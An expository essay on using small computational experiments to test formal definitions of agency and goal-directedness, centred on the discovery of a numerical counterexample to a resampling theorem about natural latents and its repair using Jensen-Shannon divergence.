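# Small Computational Experiments as Tests of Definitions of Agency

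## What it means to test a definition of agency by computing it

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) takes from earlier literature the description of an agent as an entity that acts, perceives and pursues goals. Most theorists would accept something like this, but it does not settle hard cases such as a thermostat, a bacterium, or a pattern in a computer simulation that keeps its shape as it moves. Theorists in philosophy, artificial life and AI safety have therefore proposed mathematical definitions of agency, or of parts of it such as goal-directedness, optimization and the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Some of them then compute their definitions in systems small enough to inspect completely and check whether the answers make sense. The practice goes back at least to 1974, when Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a self-maintaining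 cell.

Suppose a theorist calls a system goal-directed if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, meaning some assignment of numbers to the ways things can go. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step. If it doesn't choose at random, it can behave in only four ways: go to the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. The mouse that goes to the cheese maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to getting the cheese and 0 to missing it. But the mouse that always goes left also maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to a step left and 0 to a step right. The other two mice maximise utility functions too, so all four are equally goal-directed under this definition. A mouse that flips a coin is also goal-directed,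 because every behaviour maximises a utility function that is zero everywhere.

The trick also works for systems other than the mouse. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah constructs a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the system would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. Even a creature that only twitches, the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, maximises a utility function of this kind. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) meet the same problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where every deterministic policy can get the top score on a graded measure for pursuing its own actions. They avoid this by letting the hypothetical goal depend only on variables that the experimenter picks, leaving out the actions. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the always-left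 mouse scores zero. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions as another remedy.

### Why define agency at all

One motive is a puzzle about physics. The same laws hold in a volume of space whether or not it contains a human, and on the physicalist view that Biehl starts from, those laws determine everything that happens there. Yet a volume with a human in it differs from one without, and is usually much more dangerous. With a definition of "agent" that referred only to the states of a lawful system, we could state the difference. Biehl formally defines entities, actions and perceptions, but leaves goals for later.

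The other motive is practical. MacDermott and colleagues point out that many concerns about harm from AI are about systems that pursue goals. Nobody can measure how far a system pursues goals without first saying what that means. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, starts from the fact that researchers do not know, even in broad terms, how a learning system inside the physical world optimises realistic goals. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski describes how the need for definitions arises. One researcher proposes a plan for safe AI, another tries to show how it could fail, and the same unclear words, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs", keep turning up.

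Some people in this research community doubt that agency is a single thing. The essay *We are confused about agency* gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong description. On this view, decision theory, economics, statistics and learning theory already supply most of the concepts, and agency may resemble biological life, which has a few shared principles and many different mechanisms. If that is right, a definition that fails on one kind of agent could still be a good account of another.

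Natural latents define shared concepts rather than agents, but they are relevant to agency because goals are about something. People cared about their friends and about good-looking trees long before anyone knew of the quantum fields that trees consist of. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the inputs to human values are therefore latents, variables that people don't observe directly but use to explain or summarise what they do observe. A theory of agents with goals needs some account of which latents two different agents would share. The first step in John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is to sort out confusions about agency and abstraction together.

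Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if the observed variables are independent of each other given the latent, and an observer can determine the latent from any one of them. Temperature is their standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents make the same predictions and one agent's latent is natural, then that latent is a function of any latent that makes the observed variables independent in the other agent's model.

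### The intentional stance

Several measures of agency formalise a single idea from philosophy. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In chess, this narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works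 is an objective fact. Predictive success can also be calculated, so the idea suits anyone who wants a numerical measure. MacDermott and colleagues calculate how much better one predicts a policy by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice.

Dennett recognised the objection that, on this view, a lectern might count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, as predicted. He replies that the stance adds nothing in this case, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do.

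The reply does not automatically carry over into a formula. Suppose an experimenter models the lectern as having five options, staying or moving in one of four directions, and asks about goals concerning its position. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues then gives the lectern the highest possible score, because the goal of staying predicts its behavior perfectly and random choice predicts it badly. The measure compares the goal's predictions with those of random choice, which are much easier to beat than predictions from what one already knew about the lectern.

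### Theorems, clear cases and computability

A computation can bear on a definition in three ways, and failure means something different in each.

Computing a definition of agency can test whether a theorem about it is true. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers every probability distribution that meets its conditions, so a program can generate such distributions and check whether the conclusion holds. A single distribution that meets the conditions but violates the conclusion makes the theorem false, though a weaker version may still hold with an extra assumption or a looser bound. Finding no violation in a million distributions proves much less, because infinitely many remain unchecked. A program can settle the matter by checking every case only if the number of cases is finite.

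A computation can also test whether the definition sorts clear cases as its author intended. A counterexample has less force here, because a definition is not true or false in the way a theorem is. It is a proposal about how to use a word, or a bet that a certain quantity will be useful. When the always-left mouse comes out as goal-directed, the theorist can change the definition, restrict where it applies, or accept the result. Dennett accepts that a thermostat is an intentional system, though a very degenerate one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a policy which reliably does as badly as possible scores as high as one which does as well as possible, because neither performance looks like an accident. They also explain how to attach a minus sign for readers who disagree. The clearer the case, the harder it is to justify accepting a wrong-looking result, and it would be quite hard to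 justify accepting that lecterns have goals.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski asks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The always-left mouse is excellent by that standard, because it rules out every definition that requires only that some utility function exist. A commenter on the essay worried about the opposite mistake, that people would treat speculative objections as settled, abandon promising proposals and end up with strange ones. The commenter had plans for safe AI in mind, but the worry seems to apply at least as well to definitions, which can often be fixed with a small change.

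Two other tests are whether anyone can compute the definition and whether it gives different values to different systems. Biehl measures how far a pattern forms a single entity by taking a minimum over the ways of dividing it into parts. Ten cells can be divided in 115,975 ways and twenty in more than 50 trillion, and Biehl considers large systems out of reach without serious approximations. A definition that nobody can compute may still be right, but it can be put to the other tests only by proof. A definition that gives every system the same value is worse, because it cannot distinguish agents from other systems.

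When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that best predicts the policy. If the utility function is a neural network, the search may not find the best one, so the result is only a lower bound. A low result can mean either that there is no goal or that the search failed.

A definition can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, Shah's observation about utility functions is a theorem, and the definition fails in the mouse example because that theorem is true.

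### The mathematical tools

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A careless mouse might step towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a mouse can be "hungry" or "fed". Searching for food takes it from hungry to fed with probability 0.7, and becoming fed gives a reward of 1. A hungry mouse that searches until it eats has a 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 chance of eating within two steps.

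A *gridworld* is a small MDP in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. A 3-by-3 grid with four possible moves has nine states and 36 combinations of state and action.

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each updated at every step by the same rule from the states of its neighbours. For example, in a row of five cells, the rule might be that a cell is 1 at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1 now, counting anything beyond the edge as 0. Then 00100 becomes 01010, and after that 10001. In a gridworld, the experimenter says in advance which thing is the agent. A cellular automaton has no such label, so the experimenter has to use the definition to identify the agent, if there is one, among cells that all follow the same rule.

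*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

*Mutual information* is how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, and *conditional mutual information* is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and someone picks one at random and flips it twice. The mutual information between the two flips is 0.32 bits, because a first head makes a second more likely. For an observer who knows which coin was picked, the conditional mutual information between the flips is zero.

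*KL divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), is the expected extra log loss from using Q instead of P to predict data drawn from P. Predicting a fair coin as if it landed heads 90% of the time adds 0.74 bits of loss per flip. Predicting a coin that does land heads 90% of the time as if it were fair adds 0.53 bits, so the order of P and Q matters.

Wentworth and Lorell use these quantities to measure how close a latent is to being natural. The first error measures how far the observations are from being independent given the latent. It is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which they are independent given the latent, and for two observations it equals the conditional mutual information. The second error is the entropy that remains in the latent once an observation is known. In the drawer example, where the latent is the identity of the coin, the first error is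 zero and the second is 0.47 bits, because a single flip leaves doubt about which coin it is. If each observation is a batch of a hundred flips instead, almost no doubt remains.

A *prior* is the probability given to each hypothesis before the data are seen. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4. Someone who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely gives it 1/3 and, after seeing one head, gives another head a probability of 2/3. Wentworth and Lorell use this uniform prior in a worked example with batches of 1,000 flips, so every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely.

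### Why the systems are small

In a small system, the experimenter can check everything. The five-cell row above has 32 states. A 5-by-5 grid of cells that are on or off has about 33.5 million, which an ordinary computer can still list. But listing soon becomes impractical as systems grow, and how soon depends on what is being listed. The 3-by-3 gridworld has 262,144 deterministic policies if the mouse's move depends only on its square. The 4-by-10 grid in the experiments of MacDermott and colleagues has more than 10²⁴, with four moves per square. Their algorithm avoids listing the policies by working backwards through the states.

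The experimenter also often knows the right answer beforehand. The programmer of the always-left mouse knows that the cheese played no part in its behaviour, so if a measure of cheese-seeking gives the mouse a high score, the measure is wrong. With a real animal or a trained neural network, a surprising score might instead mean that people had misjudged it. This advantage is weaker in cellular automata, where theorists may not agree on whether a moving pattern is an individual.

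Biehl also chooses simple formal universes because a verbal account of agents can easily be one that only seems compatible with lawful physics, and because complicated systems are unnecessary until someone has shown that simple ones are not enough. *A Test Suite for Concepts* similarly criticizes work on natural latents for having too much hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples, and too few concrete cases worked through precisely.

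Small systems limit how much evidence a measure can provide. A mouse that makes one choice between two steps can score at most 0.69 nats on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. At that score, assuming a goal makes its step only twice as probable as assuming a coin flip. The maximum score rises with the number of choices and the number of options in each, so scores from a one-step world and a forty-square grid are not directly comparable.

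## A numerical counterexample to a theorem about natural latents

The theory of natural latents grew out of a project that John Wentworth planned as a series of experiments. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information about one part of a system still matters far away, and check whether it amounts to a short summary that people would recognise as one of their own concepts. The next step was to train predictors on the simulations and check whether they learned the same summaries. The final product would be a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program that finds the concepts in any environment. The direct calculation is intractable, so Wentworth first needed better algorithms. One method already worked for linear systems, and Wentworth hoped to extend it by treating chaotic systems as roughly linear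 within small regions. By September 2021, according to the project update, this had failed, because it is impossible to tell which information chaos destroys by looking at a small region. Wentworth put the experiments on hold and turned to theorems. An early one, the Telephone Theorem, is that information passing through many layers of a system is in the long run either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Numerical experiments later returned in a smaller role, mostly as checks on the theorems.

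### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Suppose there are two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The latent is a *stochastic natural latent* with error ε if it meets three conditions:

- Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε. Someone who knows the latent learns almost nothing about one observable from the other.
- First redundancy: I(X₁; Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Someone who knows X₂ learns almost nothing more about the latent from X₁.
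- Second redundancy: I(X₂; Λ | X₁) ≤ ε. Someone who knows X₁ learns almost nothing more about the latent from X₂.

Like the mediation error, the two redundancy errors are also KL divergences.

A *deterministic natural latent* also meets the mediation condition, but its redundancy errors are the leftover entropies described earlier, so the redundancy conditions are H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, since the information gained about a variable can't exceed the uncertainty that remained about it.

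Suppose again that a coin has a uniform prior on its bias, and that the observables are two batches of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Someone who has seen one batch gains about half a bit of information about the bias from the other. The bias is therefore a stochastic natural latent with an error of about half a bit, and longer batches hardly change that figure. But it is not a deterministic natural latent, because the bias has infinitely many decimal places and a batch reveals only the first one or two, which leaves infinite entropy.

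Another candidate is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so it is very nearly deterministic. But it is a poor mediator, with an error of about 3 bits. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which someone who knows only that heads were in the majority would not guess. Rounding the bias to a few levels gives a lower mediation error than the majority and less leftover entropy than the exact bias.

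Deterministic natural latents are easier to work with than stochastic ones. Adding an irrelevant coin flip to a stochastic natural latent changes none of its three errors, so the same observables can have many different stochastic natural latents. A deterministic natural latent can contain little such noise, and any two of them for the same observables nearly determine each other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) shows that the proofs are also shorter and the bounds tighter. But results about deterministic natural latents are less general, unless a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. In April 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that it does, with an error of comparable size.

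The exact case, where all three errors are zero, is easy. The possible pairs of values of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks. Each value of X₁ or X₂ occurs in only one block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the blocks can overlap. In the coin example, neighbouring biases produce overlapping numbers of heads, and there is no obvious boundary between blocks.

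### The resampling theorem and what depended on it

Wentworth and Lorell's own attempt at a proof relied on a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The theorem is about replacing a latent Λ with a new one, Λ′, drawn from P[Λ | X₂]. In the coin example, this means drawing a bias according to how probable each bias is given only the second batch. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so the first redundancy error of Λ′ is zero. According to the theorem, if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the second redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε.

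This is intuitively plausible. X₂ contains nearly all the information about Λ that the two observables contain together, so a copy of Λ made from X₂ alone should be nearly as good as the original.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025, used the theorem in its first step. They replaced the stochastic latent with a resampled one, which had one redundancy error of zero and, by the theorem, a second of at most 9ε. Applying the theorem again, with the latent and one observable swapping roles, gave the same bound for the mediation error. They then considered latents at least as good as this one for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. They showed that if two values of such an optimal latent are both compatible with some value of X₂, they imply the same distribution over X₁, so merging them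 raises no error. After all such mergers, no value of X₂ is compatible with two values of the latent, so X₂ determines the latent. The uncertainty about the latent given X₁ then equals the second redundancy error, which is at most 9ε.

A commenter on the proof gave an example where temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Resampling here means drawing a temperature that fits the state of the mirror. Merging then leaves roughly two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for temperatures at which it doesn't. Another commenter noticed that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as the fog.

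The mergers are possible only because the resampled latent has one redundancy error of exactly zero. When a commenter asked whether numerical experiments had suggested the proof, the reply was that latents optimised by computer often lacked the structure the proof needs, and that the resampling step was "load bearing". Wentworth and Lorell planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and expected to build nearly all their next work on the result.

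### The counterexample

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen wrote in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that he and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake. They had worked through the proof for a project at the research group Dovetail and felt confident of every step. They then wanted to prove a tighter bound than 9ε, so they first ran calculations to see whether one was plausible.

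The calculations produced a small discrete distribution that violates the existing bound. Nearly all of its probability is on one outcome. Under the theorem, the second redundancy error of the resampled latent should be at most 9 times the larger redundancy error of the original, but for this distribution it was more than 10 times.

Gillen had been using numpy, a Python library whose ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. When one outcome has almost all the probability, the errors are tiny differences between much larger numbers, and rounding can change them by more than their own size. Gillen and Harwood occasionally got floating-point errors and switched to sympy, a library that manipulates formulas symbolically and can evaluate them to many more digits. They still found the violation.

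Wentworth and Lorell ran the code and extended it. They tested probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, then used sympy to take the limit as the smallest probabilities went to zero. In that limit the ratio still depended on another parameter of the distribution, and as that parameter increased, the ratio exceeded the bound by more and more. Replacing 9 with a larger constant would therefore not make the theorem true.

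A simpler case shows how this can happen. A machine jams once in a trillion runs. A warning light comes on in half of the jams and never comes on without one. Let X₁ be whether the light came on, X₂ whether the machine jammed, and Λ an accurate record of whether the light came on. Since Λ is a copy of X₁, the mediation error and the second redundancy error are both zero. The first redundancy error is one bit per jam, because someone who knows only that the machine jammed cannot tell the value of Λ.

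We now resample the note from X₂, as if its writer knew only whether the machine jammed and flipped a fair coin if it did. In a quarter of all jams, the light stays off but the new note records that it came on. An observer who sees only that the light is off would give such a note a probability of about one in four trillion. Learning of the jam would raise that probability to one half, a change of about 41 bits. Weighting this change by one quarter and adding the smaller contributions from other outcomes gives a second redundancy error of 10.3 bits per jam, against an original error of one bit.

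Each time the probability of a jam halves, the ratio rises by about a quarter, so it has no upper limit. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, and in this example some have probability zero. But giving those combinations a small enough positive probability changes the errors by an arbitrarily small amount.

The bound can also fail when the errors are large enough to matter. A bit per jam is only a trillionth of a bit per run for one machine, but the errors of independent machines add up. If the observables are the lights and the jams of a trillion machines, the original error is one bit in total and the resampled error is 10.3 bits.

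### The faulty step

In the first of the proof's three steps, Wentworth and Lorell diluted the latent by defining a new variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a constant. This multiplies every error in the theorem by exactly p, so if the theorem fails for any latent, it also fails for one with arbitrarily small errors. Proving the theorem for arbitrarily small errors would therefore be enough.

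The second step replaced the KL divergence with an approximation that is easier to handle. For two distributions that are close together, D(P‖Q) ≈ 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The third step applied the triangle inequality to this distance. Three moves lead from the distribution of Λ′ given both observables to its distribution given X₁ alone, and each has an average length of at most √(ε/2). The total length is therefore at most 3√(ε/2) on average, and doubling its square gives a bound of 9ε.

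The algebra in the first step is correct, and so is the geometry, though a commenter found the step suspicious because it felt like magic. The mistake is in the second step, which drops every term of a Taylor expansion after the second. If δ = √P − √Q, each term of the expansion is P multiplied by a power of δ/√P. Wentworth and Lorell dropped the third and later powers because δ goes to zero as the errors shrink. Gillen pointed out that dilution shrinks √P at the same rate as δ, so δ/√P doesn't shrink.

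They first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the factor P still takes the third-order term to zero. It does, but the second-order term has the same factor and goes to zero just as fast, so the third-order term never becomes small relative to it. They soon agreed that the approximation holds only when Q/P is close to 1, and that dilution doesn't make it so.

Suppose P gives some rare outcome a probability of z, and Q gives it z/1,000,000. For small z, the KL divergence is about 12.8z nats, while the approximation gives 2.0z. The KL divergence remains more than six times the approximation as z shrinks. If Q makes the outcome even rarer, the gap grows, because the approximation never exceeds about 2z and the KL divergence has no upper limit. In the machine example, the rare outcome is a note saying that the light came on when it didn't.

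### Why earlier counterexamples were set aside

Wentworth and Lorell had found similar numerical counterexamples before Gillen and Harwood did. When Wentworth and Lorell began checking the new one, they wrote in the discussion of the theorem that theirs also had nearly all the weight on one outcome, but that they "thought it was just numerical error". Gillen had at first assumed the same, and spent a full day looking for the supposed error in the numpy code before starting to reconsider.

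It was reasonable at first to assume that the apparent violation was a numerical error, because floating-point arithmetic is unreliable at extreme probabilities and everyone involved believed they had a valid proof of the theorem. But the theorem also fails at extreme probabilities. A numerical error and a real violation would have produced the same suspicious output, so more runs of the same code could not have distinguished them, but calculating a single case to a hundred digits could.

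The numerical results that Wentworth and Lorell published with the theorem seemed to support it. They used a program to search for the distribution with the largest resampled error for a given sum of the two original redundancy errors. The highest ratio of resampled error to that sum it found was about 4. They took this as a sign that the true bound was tighter than 9ε, probably about 4ε, and named the step in the proof where an improvement seemed most likely. The plot was noisy, which they attributed to the optimiser sometimes missing the maximum. They discarded the results that contradicted the proof as errors.

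A search that tries only ordinary probabilities can easily miss the problem. In the machine example, the ratio is only about 2 if the machine jams once in 100 runs. The ratio passes 9 only when jams are rarer than about one in 25 billion runs.

Adding the mediation condition did not help either. Wentworth and Lorell's search had suggested that the resampled error is never much more than the sum of all three errors of the original latent. Gillen and Harwood had a case where it was 3.39 times that sum, or 9.77 times the largest of the three. In the machine example the mediation error is zero, so including it does not change the ratio.

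In the same discussion, one participant reported that the symbolic software sympy sometimes drops precision without warning, and that this had caused serious errors a couple of times. The conclusion about the resampling theorem no longer depends on the software, however, because one can check the machine example by hand.

Within days of the first comment, Wentworth and Lorell put the probability that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at more than 80%, and they considered giving up KL divergence as the measure of error. The resampling theorem is false. The claim that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one was only left unproven, and the counterexamples to resampling did not count against it. In the machine example, the original note is itself a deterministic natural latent, with an error of one bit per jam. In August 2026, Lorell published a different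 proof showing that the claim is true, with a much larger constant.

The main theorem in *Natural Latents*, the September 2025 paper, also still holds. Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents there in the deterministic sense, and their proofs do not use resampling. Without the lost result, however, they could not show that a latent meeting this stricter definition exists whenever a stochastic natural latent does.

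### The tiny mixtures counterexample

A year earlier, the same project had found a counterexample without a computer search. The theorems about translating one agent's concepts into another's assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables. Real agents never quite agree, so it would be useful to have a version in which nearly equal predictions guarantee nearly equal natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that no such version exists if disagreement is measured by KL divergence.

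The example is a channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Either the channel works and X₂ equals X₁, or it is broken and X₂ is random and unrelated to X₁. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, giving a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that it is broken. The other agent gives the same tiny probability that it works.

Each agent's predictions are then within about 50 bits of the other's, in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence are enough to move one agent's beliefs to the other's. For the agent who trusts the channel, the message itself is a natural latent, since one can read it from either end. The other agent thinks the two ends are almost certainly independent, so for that agent an empty latent is natural. Both latents have errors of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, less than a billionth of a bit, but the message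 contains a million bits of information about the observables and the empty latent contains none.

Larger channels increase the difference between the latents. With n bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵐ for the opposite hypothesis, the agents' predictions are about m bits apart, the errors are about n × 2⁻ᵐ, and the latents differ by n bits. If n grows like 2^(m/2), the errors shrink towards zero while the difference between the latents grows exponentially in m, the distance between the agents' predictions.

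An ordinary numerical search would probably never have found this. Under either hypothesis, a particular message has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, far below the smallest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. It is easy to find by reasoning, because the calculation takes a few lines once you have thought of the channel. Wentworth and Lorell found it by adapting an earlier counterexample about how much a single bit of observation can help an agent. The failure of the resampling theorem is also easy to verify by hand, but four people who studied the proof did not think of it until a computer had produced an example.

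Not everyone agreed that the channel example is a problem. One commenter argued that small amounts of evidence ought to be able to change an agent's concepts drastically. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to describe the brain in quite different terms. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis instead of looking for one latent that covers both. It would assign probabilities to them, as people do with two incompatible theories. The two agents would then share all their concepts and disagree only about which ones apply.

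This seems right about the channel, where there are two distinct hypotheses. It helps less when an agent's uncertainty does not divide so neatly, and it changes what the theorem would have to be about. The original post suggested other fixes, such as a different measure of closeness, an extra requirement that latents be robust to updates, or a theory in which both agents approximate one true distribution. An addition to the post in July 2024 gave a bound for latents built by resampling each observable from the others. The post calls this bound mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

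*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) still describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the argument for shared concepts, but adds that the two agents make different predictions, so an experiment could in principle settle their difference. In the channel example, using the channel once would be enough. If the output matches the input in all million places, even the agent who gave that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance has to conclude that the channel works.

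## How numerical search guided the repair of the natural latents theorem

The counterexample refuted the resampling theorem for errors measured by KL divergence. On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell proved a version that uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead (*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, 2025).

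### Resampling with a different measure of error

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between the distributions P and Q, then draws a sample from the chosen one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information the sample gives about the coin flip. It is therefore never more than one bit, and the order of P and Q doesn't matter.

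Let r₁ and r₂ be the two redundancy errors of a latent and m its mediation error, all measured this way. A new latent drawn from P[Λ | X₂] has a first redundancy error of zero. Lorell proved that its second redundancy error is at most (2√r₁ + √r₂)² and its mediation error at most (2√r₁ + √m)². If the original errors are all at most ε, both bounds are at most 9ε, the same figure as in the false theorem.

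Like the old proof, the new one adds up the lengths of three moves. But it measures them with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is a true distance. The triangle inequality therefore applies directly, and Lorell didn't need the approximation that made the first proof fail.

In the example of the machine and its warning light, the problem came from a resampled note that falsely recorded the light as on, with a log ratio of about 41 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. That average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no log ratio can exceed one bit. On this measure, the original latent's first redundancy error is 0.31 bits per jam, and the resampled latent's second redundancy error is 0.28 bits per jam, well below the bound of 1.25.

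Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, first with random distributions and then with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a distribution to bring it closer to breaking a bound. Neither method found a violation. A reader then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write another search, which also found no counterexample, and posted the result without reading the code. As a sensible control, the reader had Claude test the old theorem too, once in the same conversation and once in a new one, and both times it reported counterexamples. However, the gradient search for the new theorem raised every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, so it couldn't properly examine anything as rare as a one-in-a-trillion jam. This limitation matters less because the theorem has a proof.

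It is less clear that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the right measure. Lorell said it looked somewhat ad hoc and wanted a better reason to adopt it. One commenter defended KL divergence, arguing that it measures how much worse a simplified model predicts the world, and that this is what should lead different minds to the same concepts. Jensen-Shannon's cap of one bit is also a disadvantage. If X₁ and X₂ are unrelated strings of ten random bits, a latent that copies X₁ has a redundancy error of ten bits by KL divergence and 0.99 bits by Jensen-Shannon. With strings of a million bits, the KL error rises to a million bits and the Jensen-Shannon error only to almost exactly one.

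Wentworth and Lorell had also tried to save what they could under KL divergence. Their "chainability" conjecture was that if a distribution is forced to satisfy several independence conditions one after another, the total error, measured from the original distribution, is at most a constant times the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately. A quick numerical test supported one case. Lorell then found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, which covered arbitrary patterns of independence. These did not rule out the version for the two redundancy conditions, and after an evening of exchanges with a language model they had a proof of it.

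In the machine example, imposing both redundancy conditions gives an error of 0.86 bits per jam, within the one bit that this result allows. The resampling theorem needs the error measured from the resampled distribution, which is the 10.3 bits that made the theorem fail. The false note is impossible in the original distribution, so a KL divergence measured from there gives it no weight. In the resampled distribution, the false note is a quarter as likely as a jam. A commenter on Lorell's post suggested that this change of weights is why the original theorem failed.

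### The search for the best latents

None of these results showed that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one under KL divergence, so Harwood and Gillen tested that claim numerically. For a given distribution over X₁ and X₂, their program searched for the stochastic latent with the smallest total error and the deterministic latent with the smallest, then compared the two errors. If the ratio of deterministic to stochastic error could grow without limit, the claim would be false. Gillen spent much of a week in October 2025 looking for distributions that would make the ratio grow this way, but the deterministic error was never more than twice the stochastic error.

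Two simple deterministic latents explain much of the numerical results. A *copy latent* equals one of the observables. If Λ = X₁, then X₁ determines Λ exactly, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The only error is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains once X₂ is known, H(X₁ | X₂). A *constant latent* always has the same value, so both redundancy errors are zero. But it explains none of the dependence between the observables, so its mediation error is their full mutual information, I(X₁; X₂).

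Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that disagree with probability 0.1. Someone who sees one bit is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is the error of the copy latent. The error of the constant latent is the mutual information, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so the copy latent has the smaller error. If the bits disagree more than about 11% of the time, the constant latent has the smaller error.

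Both kinds of latent exist for every distribution, so some deterministic latent always has an error of at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). For pairs of fair bits, the program found no deterministic latent with an error below this bound.

Stochastic latents can have a smaller total error than the copy latent. In the best ones the program found for strongly correlated bits, the latent nearly always records the shared value when the bits agree and is a coin flip when they disagree. If the bits disagree with probability 0.1, the best such latent records the wrong value in about 4% of the cases where they agree. Its three errors add up to about 0.27 bits, so the copy latent's error is about 1.75 times as large.

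In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for two fair bits in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In the numerical results, some of the latent's probabilities always came out at one half, so they fixed these and used Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics, to solve for the one that remained. The solution is a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They showed that every small change to the resulting latent increases its error, but they did not rule out a very different latent with a lower error. The deterministic error was at most 1.818 times the stochastic error, and this ratio peaked near the point where copying and the constant latent tie.

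A still better stochastic latent would make the ratio larger, so 1.818 was not a safe upper limit even for fair bits. Harwood and Gillen's graphs also covered only latents with two values.

Larger observables were harder to search. For pairs of variables with three values each, one optimiser varied the distribution while another looked for the best latents for each distribution. The worst ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that arose because the inner search had got stuck on a poor latent. However, the search missed cases at least as bad as those already known for two-valued variables, where the worst ratio is above 1.79. A two-valued variable is a three-valued one that never takes its third value, so the worst ratio for three values must be at least as high as for two.

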